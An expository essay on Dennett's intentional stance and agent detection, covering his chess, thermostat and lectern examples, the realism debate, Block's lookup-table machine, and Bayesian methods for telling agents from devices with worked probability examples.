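# The intentional stance and agent detection: when a system is usefully described as having goals and beliefs

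## Dennett's three ways of predicting a system

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that has goals and beliefs about its situation, and does whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. People constantly take this stance towards one another. They also take it towards dogs, chess programs, companies and, half-jokingly, thermostats. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the term in *Intentional Systems* (1971), reworked the idea in *True Believers* (1981) and returned to it in a handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). He made it into a theory of what beliefs and goals are, in which having them means being predictable in this way.

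Agent detection is the related problem of deciding whether a system is an agent, what its goals are, and where the boundary lies between it and its surroundings. Since 2016, researchers have tried to express Dennett's idea in mathematical definitions that give either a yes-or-no answer or a number. Dennett's own first example was a chess computer.

### One chess computer, three predictions

Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. You could predict the chess computer's next move this way by taking the electrical state of its hardware, adding the energy of your keystrokes, and tracing the effects through the circuits until the machine prints a reply. This works in principle, but there would be too many variables for any calculator to handle, and Dennett thought the enormous labour would also be pointless. People mostly use the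 physical stance for breakdowns, where a single fact about the hardware is enough to make the prediction, such as that the computer will print nothing because it isn't plugged in.

The *design stance* predicts a system by assuming that it works as someone designed it, or as natural selection shaped it, to work. An opponent who has a copy of the computer's program can predict its moves by working through the instructions by hand, without analyzing the electronics. The predictor can divide the machine coarsely, into a part that generates strategies and a part that tests their consequences, or finely, into transistors and switches. Either way, the method requires knowing the design and doing the work of running it, and the prediction fails when a part fails. Dennett's simpler example is an alarm clock. Anyone can tell from its face when it will ring, without knowing whether there is a spring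 or a battery inside, but predicting what it will do when somebody pumps it full of liquid helium requires physics.

Dennett held that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The remaining way to predict a program's move was to work out the best move, given the rules and aim of chess, and expect the program to make it. This is the *intentional stance*. It requires very little information about the machine, neither a wiring diagram nor the program, but the predictor must be able to play chess.

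Dennett acknowledged that such predictions are precarious. The program may have a flaw that makes it play badly. The predictor may misjudge what information the program has, such as whether it knows that this opponent cannot see four moves ahead. There may be no single best move, or the predictor may be too weak a player to find it. Dennett later answered some of these problems by arguing that a prediction can be useful without identifying the exact move. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, but he guessed that perhaps half a dozen have anything to recommend them, and a predictor using the intentional stance can rule out the rest.

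The design stance gives faster predictions than the physical stance, but it assumes that nothing has broken. The intentional stance is faster still, but it also assumes that the design is good. The same person can use all three without contradiction, taking the intentional stance when playing against a machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

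### The recipe

Dennett laid out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett spelled out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. The predictor attributes to it all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. A person in a lecture room, for example, has beliefs about where the door is but probably none about the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, although the evidence for both is in plain view. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. She may wrongly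 believe that a shop is shut, for instance, because Jones told her so and Jones is usually right. For desires, the predictor starts with a basic list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to those ends. The predictor also assumes that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate when its performance gives reason to.

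Dennett uses a mouse to show how little knowledge the intentional stance requires. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone who has never studied mouse brains or maze experiments can still predict that it will go to the cheese.

An obvious objection to this procedure is that it might fit any behaviour. We can infer a desire from an action only if we already assume a belief, and vice versa. When a prediction about a person fails, we say that he can't have heard, or that he must want something else, long before we say that he is irrational. Dennett accepted that the reasoning is circular, but he thought three things constrain it: what the creature demonstrably needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the presumption that natural selection has produced a fairly good design. He also pointed out that an intentional prediction made in advance can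 fail. For example, he was ready to bet that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five.

But Dennett also conceded that we would learn nothing from the success of that bet about how mathematicians' heads work, since the same prediction would hold for any Martians we could talk to. The intentional stance assumes rationality and so cannot explain it. Dennett called this assumption a loan of intelligence, meaning that a theorist must later explain the assumed intelligence by describing a mechanism that behaves suitably without any little reader of messages inside.

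### The lectern and the thermostat

An *intentional system*, in the 1971 definition, is one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This definition is very easy to meet. Dennett applied the strategy to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best way to ground. In *True Believers* he made the definition stricter, requiring that the strategy predict the system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and argued that being such a system is all there is to being a believer. Whether beliefs of that kind are real or merely useful is a separate dispute.

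Dennett raised the objection that his definition might not exclude anything. His example was the lectern he was speaking from, though a stone would work as well. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour perfectly.

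Dennett answered that the intentional stance adds nothing to our predictions about the lectern. We already knew it would stay still, and we made up beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical way to make predictions. His answer seems right about lecterns, but it changes the test. The stance now has to work better than some alternative, and Dennett did not say precisely what that alternative is.

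Unlike a stone, a thermostat does different things in different circumstances, and we can correctly predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, it turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". But the intentional stance adds very little here, because any engineer can make the same prediction from the mechanism with hardly more effort.

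Dennett considered the thermostat about the simplest intentional system worth discussing. He first granted it half a dozen beliefs, then argued that they have little content, since the device has no concept of heat or boilers. The same control mechanism, connected to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The thermostat can "believe" only that some A is too F or too G, and the only reason to say that A is this room is that someone has connected the device to the room's boiler.

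Dennett then imagined a more capable thermostat, which could see occupants shivering, had enough information about geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and bought its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the same internal parts could do, until there is practically only one way to interpret its internal states. Dennett found no point in this progression at which real belief begins, so he treated the large difference between a simple thermostat and a person as one of degree.

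The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a self-described ally of Dennett, wanted a lower limit on which systems count as having beliefs and wants. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a *unity condition*, which allows talk of beliefs and wants only where it groups together episodes that no single mechanical description would group. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover all the facts, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. In each of its situations, or in ones much like them, the animal can do something that will bring it food. That is what the situations have in common, and it can't be described without the notion of getting food.

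Dennett illustrated this in 1971 with a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If the bar is then moved an inch further away, a law about bodily movements predicts that the mouse will jab its nose into empty air. Someone who treats the mouse as wanting the food would predict a fifth step instead.

The thermostat fails Bennett's condition because it has only one kind of input and one kind of output. Bennett allowed that things can meet the condition to different degrees, but added that some can still fail it entirely. The condition seems an improvement on the reply to the lectern example because it specifies the alternative to be ruled out, a mechanical description of the same behaviour. But it doesn't settle what counts as a single description. A long enough list of stimuli and responses would also cover the food-seeking animal,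 so someone has to decide when a list is too long.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had been more relaxed about thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) he kept apart two things that Dennett tended to run together. To ascribe a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict it, or repair it. Ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. That accounts rather well for the thermostat's odd position: one can say that it believes the room is cold, and there is seldom any reason to bother. (Causal tests ask something different again, whether the device would have behaved otherwise had its actions had other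 effects.)

### Useful to whom, and compared with what

Whether a system is usefully described as an agent depends on the observer's position. McCarthy showed that this is true even for an observer who has a program's complete listing. The observer may be unable to see the program's present state directly, and a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. No finite number of simulations will yield a general statement about what the program does, whereas a statement about its goals might. McCarthy described all of these as limits on what we can find out and compute.

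Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He answered that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would succeed if we did is an objective fact. Even if so, measuring that success requires a baseline, and he used more than one. With the lectern, he compared the intentional stance with what we already knew, and with the chess computer, he compared it with the other predictions a human opponent could make. Anyone who wants to write the criterion as a formula has to choose what the observer knows and which rival description to compare against, and those choices can change whether a thermostat counts as a believer.

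### Some vocabulary, with a mouse

The formal criteria share a few concepts, which the mouse between the cat and the cheese can illustrate. Time runs in steps. At each step, the mouse receives an *observation* from the environment (such as a glimpse of the cat on the left) and responds with an *action* (go left, go right or stay put). The *history* is the record of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, such as "after glimpsing the cat on the left, go right with probability 0.9, and go left or stay put with probability 0.05 each". The definition of a policy involves no goals, so even the lectern has one, which is to stay put with probability 1 whatever happens.

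A *utility function* represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to each outcome or history. Suppose the cheese has a utility of 1 for the mouse, the cat −5, and staying put 0. Let p be the mouse's confidence that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right. Going right then has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5), or 6p − 5. At p = 0.9, this is 0.4, which is better than staying put, so a rational mouse goes right. If its desires stay the same but its confidence falls to p = 0.8, the expected utility is −0.2, so it stays put.

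Explanations can be compared by their *likelihood*, the probability each gives to the behaviour that actually occurred. Suppose that in ten trials the mouse goes for the cheese nine times and stays put once. If it wants the cheese and goes for it with probability 0.9, taking each of the other two actions with probability 0.05, the likelihood is 0.9⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.019. If it picks among the three actions at random, the likelihood is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017. The first likelihood is more than a thousand times the second.

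Likelihood converts directly into *description length*. An efficient code uses −log₂ q bits to record an event of probability q, so likelier events take fewer bits. The ten trials take about 5.7 bits under the cheese hypothesis and 15.8 under random choice, a saving of about 10 bits. But the hypothesis takes bits to state as well, and a utility function with beliefs attached takes more than "picks at random". If it takes 30 bits more, ten trials don't save enough to offset the difference, but forty trials in the same proportions do, because they save about 41 bits. This is one way to give Dennett's "voluminously" a meaning. It also excludes the lectern, because "stays put" already predicts its behaviour so well that recording it needs no further bits, and adding beliefs and desires could only make the account longer.

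Random choice is a weak baseline for comparison. The rule "go to the side away from the cat", with the same allowance for slips, fits the ten trials exactly as well as the explanation based on wanting cheese, and the rule is probably shorter.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour and looks for a utility function that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Even with one mouse and one choice, different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same behaviour. If the mouse stays put, it may value the cheese at 1 and be only 80 per cent sure where the cat is. Or it may be 90 per cent sure and value the cheese at 0.5, which makes going right worth −0.05.

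## Whether beliefs and goals are real or only useful descriptions

When two sets of beliefs and values predict a mouse's behavior equally well, we may naturally suspect that the mouse doesn't really have either, and that talk of beliefs is only a convenient way to keep track of what animals and people do. Philosophers call this view *instrumentalism*. A *realist* thinks that a person either has a given belief or lacks it, as with a virus, and that a good enough science of the brain could find out which.

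Dennett wanted something in between. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that nobody can discern it without taking the intentional stance. Some philosophers thought this was a dodge. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to show that it is a respectable position, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. We predict one another very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires.
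2. Nobody can predict pure randomness, so this success depends on some order in the world.
3. A body of data contains order, or a *pattern*, if some description of it is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description.
4. A description of people in terms of beliefs and desires is far shorter than a complete list of their movements, and accurate enough to bet on.
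5. So the pattern is real, and beliefs are real in the way that other abstract things are when they help to describe a real pattern.

Dennett claimed only that this argument was quite possibly right about beliefs, because a parallel argument is demonstrably right about simpler things. Very few of his opponents rejected the first step. Even Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to do away with beliefs, admired the predictive power of everyday psychology. The argument depends mostly on its third and fifth steps.

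Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics attacked the comparison from both sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, since it is strictly false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two points. Fred Dretske thought they were real, since the resultant force does act through a point. Dennett responded by inventing some silly points, including his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. Lost sock centres and centres of gravity have the same claim to exist as mathematical objects, but only centres of gravity help describe real forces, and Dennett wanted beliefs to be real in that sense. He left the question of whether abstract objects exist at all to others.

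### Five bars and some noise

For the third step, Dennett used the simple case of six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white along each row, which gives five black bars, but printed some dots in the wrong colour at random. The bars are obvious in the cleanest frame, where 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, but nobody can see them in the worst, where half are wrong.

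Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of one of these frames. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett proposed sending the rule for the bars and then a list of exceptions (dots 57, 88 and so on). At 1 per cent noise there are about nine exceptions, and a number up to 900 takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. At 10 per cent noise the list has about ninety entries and takes about 900 bits, which saves nothing, even though the bars are still easy to see.

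A better code recovers the saving by marking each dot as "right" or "wrong" according to the rule and using −log₂ q bits for a mark with probability q. At 10 per cent noise, each "wrong" takes 3.32 bits and each "right" only 0.152. The 90 wrong dots then take 299 bits and the 810 right ones take 123, for a total of 422. For a proportion p of wrong dots, the total in bits is 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)].

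| Wrong dots | Numbered list of errors (bits) | Efficient code (bits) | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 2,970 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule for the bars also takes some bits. If it takes 50, the description is still 27 bits shorter than the plain list of dots at 33 per cent noise, but 50 bits longer at 50 per cent. Dennett concluded that the last frame does not contain the pattern, although the same program made all the frames. On his criterion, whether a pattern is real depends on the data and not on how the data were produced.

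Giving each frame a name and sending only that name, such as the letter F, would not shorten the message. Dennett pointed out that the code would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, so the names would have to be 900 bits long.

James McAllister, a philosopher of science, reads Dennett as proposing two tests for a real pattern. It must describe the dots on the page economically, and it must be *projectable*, which means that it carries over to new cases. Dennett did treat each frame of dots as a window on a much larger world of data, and he liked to describe people who use real patterns as getting rich by betting on the next dot. Beliefs need to pass the second test too, because a short summary of everything a dead man did would be of little use if no one could ever have used it to predict him.

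### A chess player made of dots

Dots on a page don't do anything, so Dennett moved on to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It uses a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off.

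When three cells in a horizontal line are on, the middle one has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells just above and below the middle each have three, so they come on, and the line becomes vertical. One tick later it is horizontal again. The glider, a shape of five cells, reappears after four ticks one cell further along a diagonal. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to its original shape.

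Strictly speaking, nothing moves in Conway's Game of Life; cells stay where they are and turn on and off. But someone who talks about gliders can predict a good deal without computing any cells, as long as no stray debris gets in the way. Predicting this way corresponds to the design stance. It is riskier than applying the rule to every cell, which never fails, but it takes much less work.

In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters in Conway's Game of Life. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a computer could run a chess program, and Dennett asked us to imagine one playing against itself. From a distance it would look like a hazy glow. An observer who guessed what it was, and worked out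 which streams of gliders stood for which moves, could predict the next stream by looking for White's best move. Otherwise, the observer would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which is roughly a billion billion small steps.

The example is useful for the realism dispute because its physics has only one rule and is completely visible. Nobody can claim that the chess player needs some hidden ingredient, or that the cells do anything other than follow the rule. If there is a chess player, it exists because of how the cells are arranged.

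The interpretation of the chess computer is fixed in advance and keeps working. A sceptic might still object that the chess player exists only under an interpretation, since somebody had to decide that this stream of gliders means "rook takes queen". With enough ingenuity, one could also read chess moves into a random arrangement of dots, but that would take a new reading for every tick, and the readings would soon take up more room than the dots.

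### What the Martian misses

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a human counterpart to the Game of Life as an objection. In it, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They don't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat, so it seems that from their point of view we have no beliefs.

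Dennett answered that the Martians would be unable to see or describe what physically different events can have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone. But they would not see that he could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or that a different broker could have placed the order by different means, with the same effect on the market.

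He then imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and both contestants hear her side of the conversation. Somebody dear to her is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying wine. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating a vast number of events, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The human knows nothing about the junction, so the human's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

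An audience member in Oxford objected to Dennett that the Martian could include the human in his calculations. The Martian would then know the human's prediction in advance and would not be surprised by it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter with so little information had produced a true sentence about the car.

Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley found a more serious problem with Dennett's Martian argument. In their example, a rock tumbles down a rugged slope with a line painted across it halfway down. A human sees that nothing will catch the rock, so it must cross the line on its way to the bottom. A Martian who can only calculate the rock's path bounce by bounce would find this prediction as magical as the one about the car, yet the rock has no beliefs. It appears that Dennett's Martian is bad at every kind of shortcut, and that his bafflement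 about the Gardners tells us nothing special about the mind.

The natural repair is to let the Martian reason as the human did about the rock, inferring what must happen in between from where a thing starts and where it will end up. McGregor and Chrisley thought that some systems still require more than this. They described, in purely physical terms, a "blob" that can anticipate the movements of a ball. They argued that we can't make sense of a scientist's success in predicting the blob unless we suppose that the scientist attributes to it some primitive relative of beliefs and desires.

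They took this approach because they thought Dennett's account was circular. He defined the intentional stance as treating something as having beliefs and desires, and then defined having beliefs as being predictable from the intentional stance. We can avoid this circularity if we can first pick out a class of physical systems and then find that predicting them takes concepts like belief. This seems a better strategy than Dennett's, although it covers only the most rudimentary cases. It also leaves others to find out what physical change turns a system that doesn't need such a description into one that does.

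### Can usefulness make a belief real?

A critic can accept that talking about beliefs saves a lot of work and still deny that this makes beliefs real. A road map is useful even though it leaves out most details of the road. How useful a description is also depends on who uses it, whereas whether I believe there is milk in the fridge should depend on me.

One of Dennett's answers is that his criterion does not refer to anyone's purposes. If you cut the 900 dots into groups of four and print each group as a symbol, people will no longer notice the bars, but the short description still exists. Patterns we have never suspected may be obvious to creatures with other senses. Which patterns we notice and care about does depend on us.

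Another argument for treating beliefs and goals as real is that the usefulness of these descriptions needs explaining. A nautical chart of the coast of Maine works better there than a road map of Kansas because the chart is right about the coast. Richard Rorty was inclined to think that the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett asked how Rorty would then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but one that nobody has ever got rich by betting on.

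A third answer is Dennett's view that anyone who finds a pattern of belief that predicts behaviour has found a causal power, in the ordinary sense that altering one thing alters another. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York read English. Changing the colour of the lettering makes less difference than changing what people can read in it, so to predict the crowd we have to ask what the sign will lead people to believe.

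Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains separate structures for them, something like sentences in an inner language. Our behaviour would then show a clean inner pattern partly covered by noise, like the bars in Dennett's frames. Dennett replied with more frames, made by a program that scattered black dots more thickly around five points, with no edges anywhere, and then repeatedly sharpened the contrast. The result again looked like five bars. A process without sharp edges can therefore produce a pattern that has them, and Dennett suspected that this was true of beliefs, which look definite because we put them into words. He did not rule out Fodor's theory, but he denied that the success of everyday psychology proves it.

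Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern than the one we describe with beliefs and goals, making the old one obsolete. Dennett agreed that a description of every neuron would be more accurate, but it would be nearly as long as the data themselves, and he doubted anyone would find it worth using.

Dennett's middle position means accepting that in odd cases, or in cases of self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes. For example, a man in a bar once telephoned a colleague of Dennett's to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the colleague said no, the man swore and hung up. There may be no fact about whether he really believed that rabbits were birds. Dennett's view also allows two attributions of belief to work equally well overall while differing about particular cases. A realist will say that instrumentalists have always said this.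 Dennett thought that *why* there is no fact of the matter is itself an objective question, and he didn't much care which label people gave him.

### Block's lookup table

All of these answers concern patterns in behaviour, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argued that behaviour could never be enough. He rejected the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. By "intelligent" he meant capable of thought or reason, not cleverer than average.

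Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. To give the replies some character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the conversations in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When you type again, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth.

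Block imagined a machine that gives a sensible reply to anything, but only by looking replies up. He thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems brilliant only to people who don't know how he does it.

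Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is also a problem for Dennett. The best way to predict what it will say is to ask what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. Describing her beliefs and wants would take a book or two, while the stored conversations would more than fill the universe. The description is far shorter than the data and also works for conversations that nobody has tried yet, so the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion.

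An obvious reply is that no one could build Block's machine, which stores every sensible hour-long conversation. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences per conversation, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Dennett similarly argued that making a system cope with 10 per cent more inputs tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite and fast yet cope with almost anything, so they must contain very economical principles. If we can reliably predict a system from the intentional stance, its internal structure can't be arbitrary.

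Block replied that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. Someone could add to the definition that the system must avoid this explosion in size, but that would concede Block's point that what goes on inside matters. He also noted that human brains may not avoid the explosion either, but only put it off for long enough.

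Others might object that the machine can talk for only an hour, whereas a person can go on indefinitely. Block answered that people have a limit too, since no one could converse for five hundred years, and that the programmers could make the table long enough to last a human lifetime.

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agreed with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but thought that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If so, Block has not found two systems that behave alike and differ in intelligence. But Block designed the machine to give whatever replies an intelligent person might give, so it seems we could find a difference in behaviour only by counting where the replies came from as part of the behaviour. That is close to what Block meant by looking inside.

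Block's lookup-table example seems decisive against defining belief by behaviour alone. It is a much weaker guide to systems that anyone will actually meet, because any system of a practical size that converses this well must be doing more than looking up answers. Block also accepted that a thinking system could differ from us inside, and he was happy to call Martians intelligent if their minds worked on quite different principles, as long as those principles weren't the lookup table's.

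### Whether thermostats act

Thermostats raise the same question about much simpler behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a long disagreement over whether they are agents. Some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents. Others, including Dretske and the philosopher Hans Jonas, hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent but does not really act.

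Dretske accepted that simple devices can carry information. He allowed that a compass needle is, in a limited sense, about magnetic north, because north makes it point that way. He objected to the thermostat example because an engineer connected its sensor to the boiler for the engineer's own reasons. Jonas objected that a thermostat has nothing at stake. It serves a purpose but has none of its own, whereas an animal must keep feeding itself to go on existing.

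Dennett could reply that we have a designer too. He said that the intentional stance works on thermostats because they are well designed, and on people because evolution has designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. He could then ask why a purpose that comes from natural selection should count if one that comes from an engineer doesn't. This objection has some force against Dretske, but he can answer that animals also learn, and so acquire connections that no designer gave them. It has little force against Jonas, who can say that evolution has produced creatures with needs and engineers so far have not.

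McGregor and colleagues ask what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. In their *as-if* programme, the researcher first chooses a formal theory of rationality, then specifies particular beliefs and goals. If the system's effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that would be rational under that theory, given those beliefs and goals, the system is an as-if agent with respect to them. A thermostat might qualify with the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and the belief that the boiler heats it. Even if Dretske and Jonas are right, we still need to explain why this description fits.

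McGregor and colleagues are more permissive than Dennett about what can be described as an agent. Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance gave no advantage in predicting it. McGregor and colleagues treat mechanical and intentional descriptions as compatible explanations of the same behaviour, and in their framework every system has at least a trivial description as an agent. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but separating mice from stones then requires a further test, because both are as-if agents.

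### Evidence of agency

Dennett's test can also be treated as evidence that something is an agent, rather than as a definition of an agent. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if we can't explain it well otherwise, this is evidence that it really is one. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains how things move, without thinking that gravity consists in being a good explanation.

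List treats behaviour as evidence of agency, so he can accept that a system might behave just like an agent without being one. On his view, finding a lookup table inside Block's machine shows that the evidence was misleading. Dennett's definition does not allow for this possibility. But List then needs to say what agency is, apart from the evidence for it. He defines an agent as something that can act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, where beliefs represent how things are and desires represent how they are to be. This leaves open which internal states count as representing anything, a question Fodor and Dennett were already arguing about.

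List argues that calling an artificial system an agent can be more than a useful fiction, even if the system is only running an algorithm. He compares it to a person, who is only a lot of cells at one level of description but still votes for reasons. He grants that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which counts against its having stable beliefs. But he thinks whether it has any is largely an empirical question, because an accurate picture of the world might help even a system trained only to predict text.

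The Martians are also a problem for List, since they can explain everything without mentioning agents. His account of causes offers an answer. Suppose I raise my arm in a committee because I intend to vote yes. Without the intention I would not have raised it, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances I still would have. The exact state of my neurons fails the first condition, because my arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had been slightly different. So the intention made the difference, whoever is observing. This argument restates Dennett's point about the stockbroker's fingers as a claim about causes.

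But this test alone is easy to pass. If someone turns up a thermostat's dial, the boiler will stay on until the room is warmer, whatever the season or the exact state of the wiring. The dial setting makes the difference, much as my intention does. If thermostats are not agents, the reason must be that we can explain them just as well without mentioning goals.

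## Comparing an agent description with a mechanical one

To test whether we can explain a thermostat just as well without goals, we need an explanation of each kind and a common scale for comparing them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used probability as the scale. They set up one family of hypotheses in which a system pursues a goal and another in which it only responds to its inputs, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each family is given the system's behaviour. They describe a device directly by its input-output rule, and an agent by a function it optimises, from which they derive its behaviour.

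Any system can be described either as an agent or as a mechanism, and Orseau and colleagues compared the two descriptions for three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws give this path directly, whereas someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example was a game-playing computer, for which they chose the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead through possible moves. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

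Orseau and colleagues treated the device description as a version of Dennett's physical stance and left the design stance aside. Their device rules look more like the design stance, though, because a rule such as "Turn when there is a wall in front" describes how a thing works without specifying what it is made of.

### Two mixtures with equal weight

An observer who is wondering whether something is a device doesn't know *which* device it might be. Orseau and colleagues therefore used a *mixture*, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. Each possible device d is a policy with a prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The likelihood of the observed actions under the device mixture is

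M_d = Σ w_d × (probability that device d gives to those actions).

The agent mixture, M_g, works the same way, but its hypotheses are goals. For each utility function u, the observer works out the best action in each situation by planning in a model of the environment. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer assumes the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If several actions tie for best, each is equally likely. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε either, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start.

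Averaging over all error rates gives a simple formula. Suppose there are A possible actions, with exactly one best action at each step, and the system takes the best one in k of its T steps. The likelihood of its behaviour, given the goal, is then

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (A − 1)^(T − k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The agent mixture is the weighted average of these likelihoods over all the goals.

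Finally, the observer gives the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The odds in favour of "agent" are M_g divided by M_d. Orseau and colleagues called this probability subjective because observers who consider different devices or goals, or weight them differently, can reach different verdicts on the same behaviour. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) describes human judgements similarly. People infer an intention partly from the movements they see and partly from what they already expected, although researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

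### Ten steps along a corridor

Suppose a system can move in four directions and might want to reach one of four balloons. We watch it take ten steps along a corridor towards one of them, which it hasn't reached yet. The walls leave only one best action at each step, and the system takes it every time.

If the system wants that balloon, but we know nothing about its error rate, the probability that its first step will be a best one is 1/2. After one such step, the probability for the next is 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The likelihood of all ten is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. This balloon is one of four equally likely goals, and the others can only add to the total, so the agent mixture gives the path a likelihood of at least 1/44. If all four balloons lay further along the same corridor, the same steps would be best for every goal, and the total would be 1/11.

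The simplest device mixture ignores the surroundings and gives each of the four actions a fixed but unknown probability. If all combinations of probabilities are equally likely at the start, the probability that the next action will be "up" is (ups so far + 1) / (steps so far + 4). Ten upward steps in a row then have a likelihood of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, or 1/286. The odds in favour of an agent are 286/44, or 6.5 to 1, so the probability of an agent is about 0.87.

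Suppose the corridor has a corner, so that the system takes five steps up and then five to the right. The agent mixture still gives this path a likelihood of at least 1/44, because the goal explains the turn. The device mixture mostly predicts "up" after the first five steps, so it gives the whole path a likelihood of only 1/72,072. The odds in favour of an agent rise to at least 1,638 to 1.

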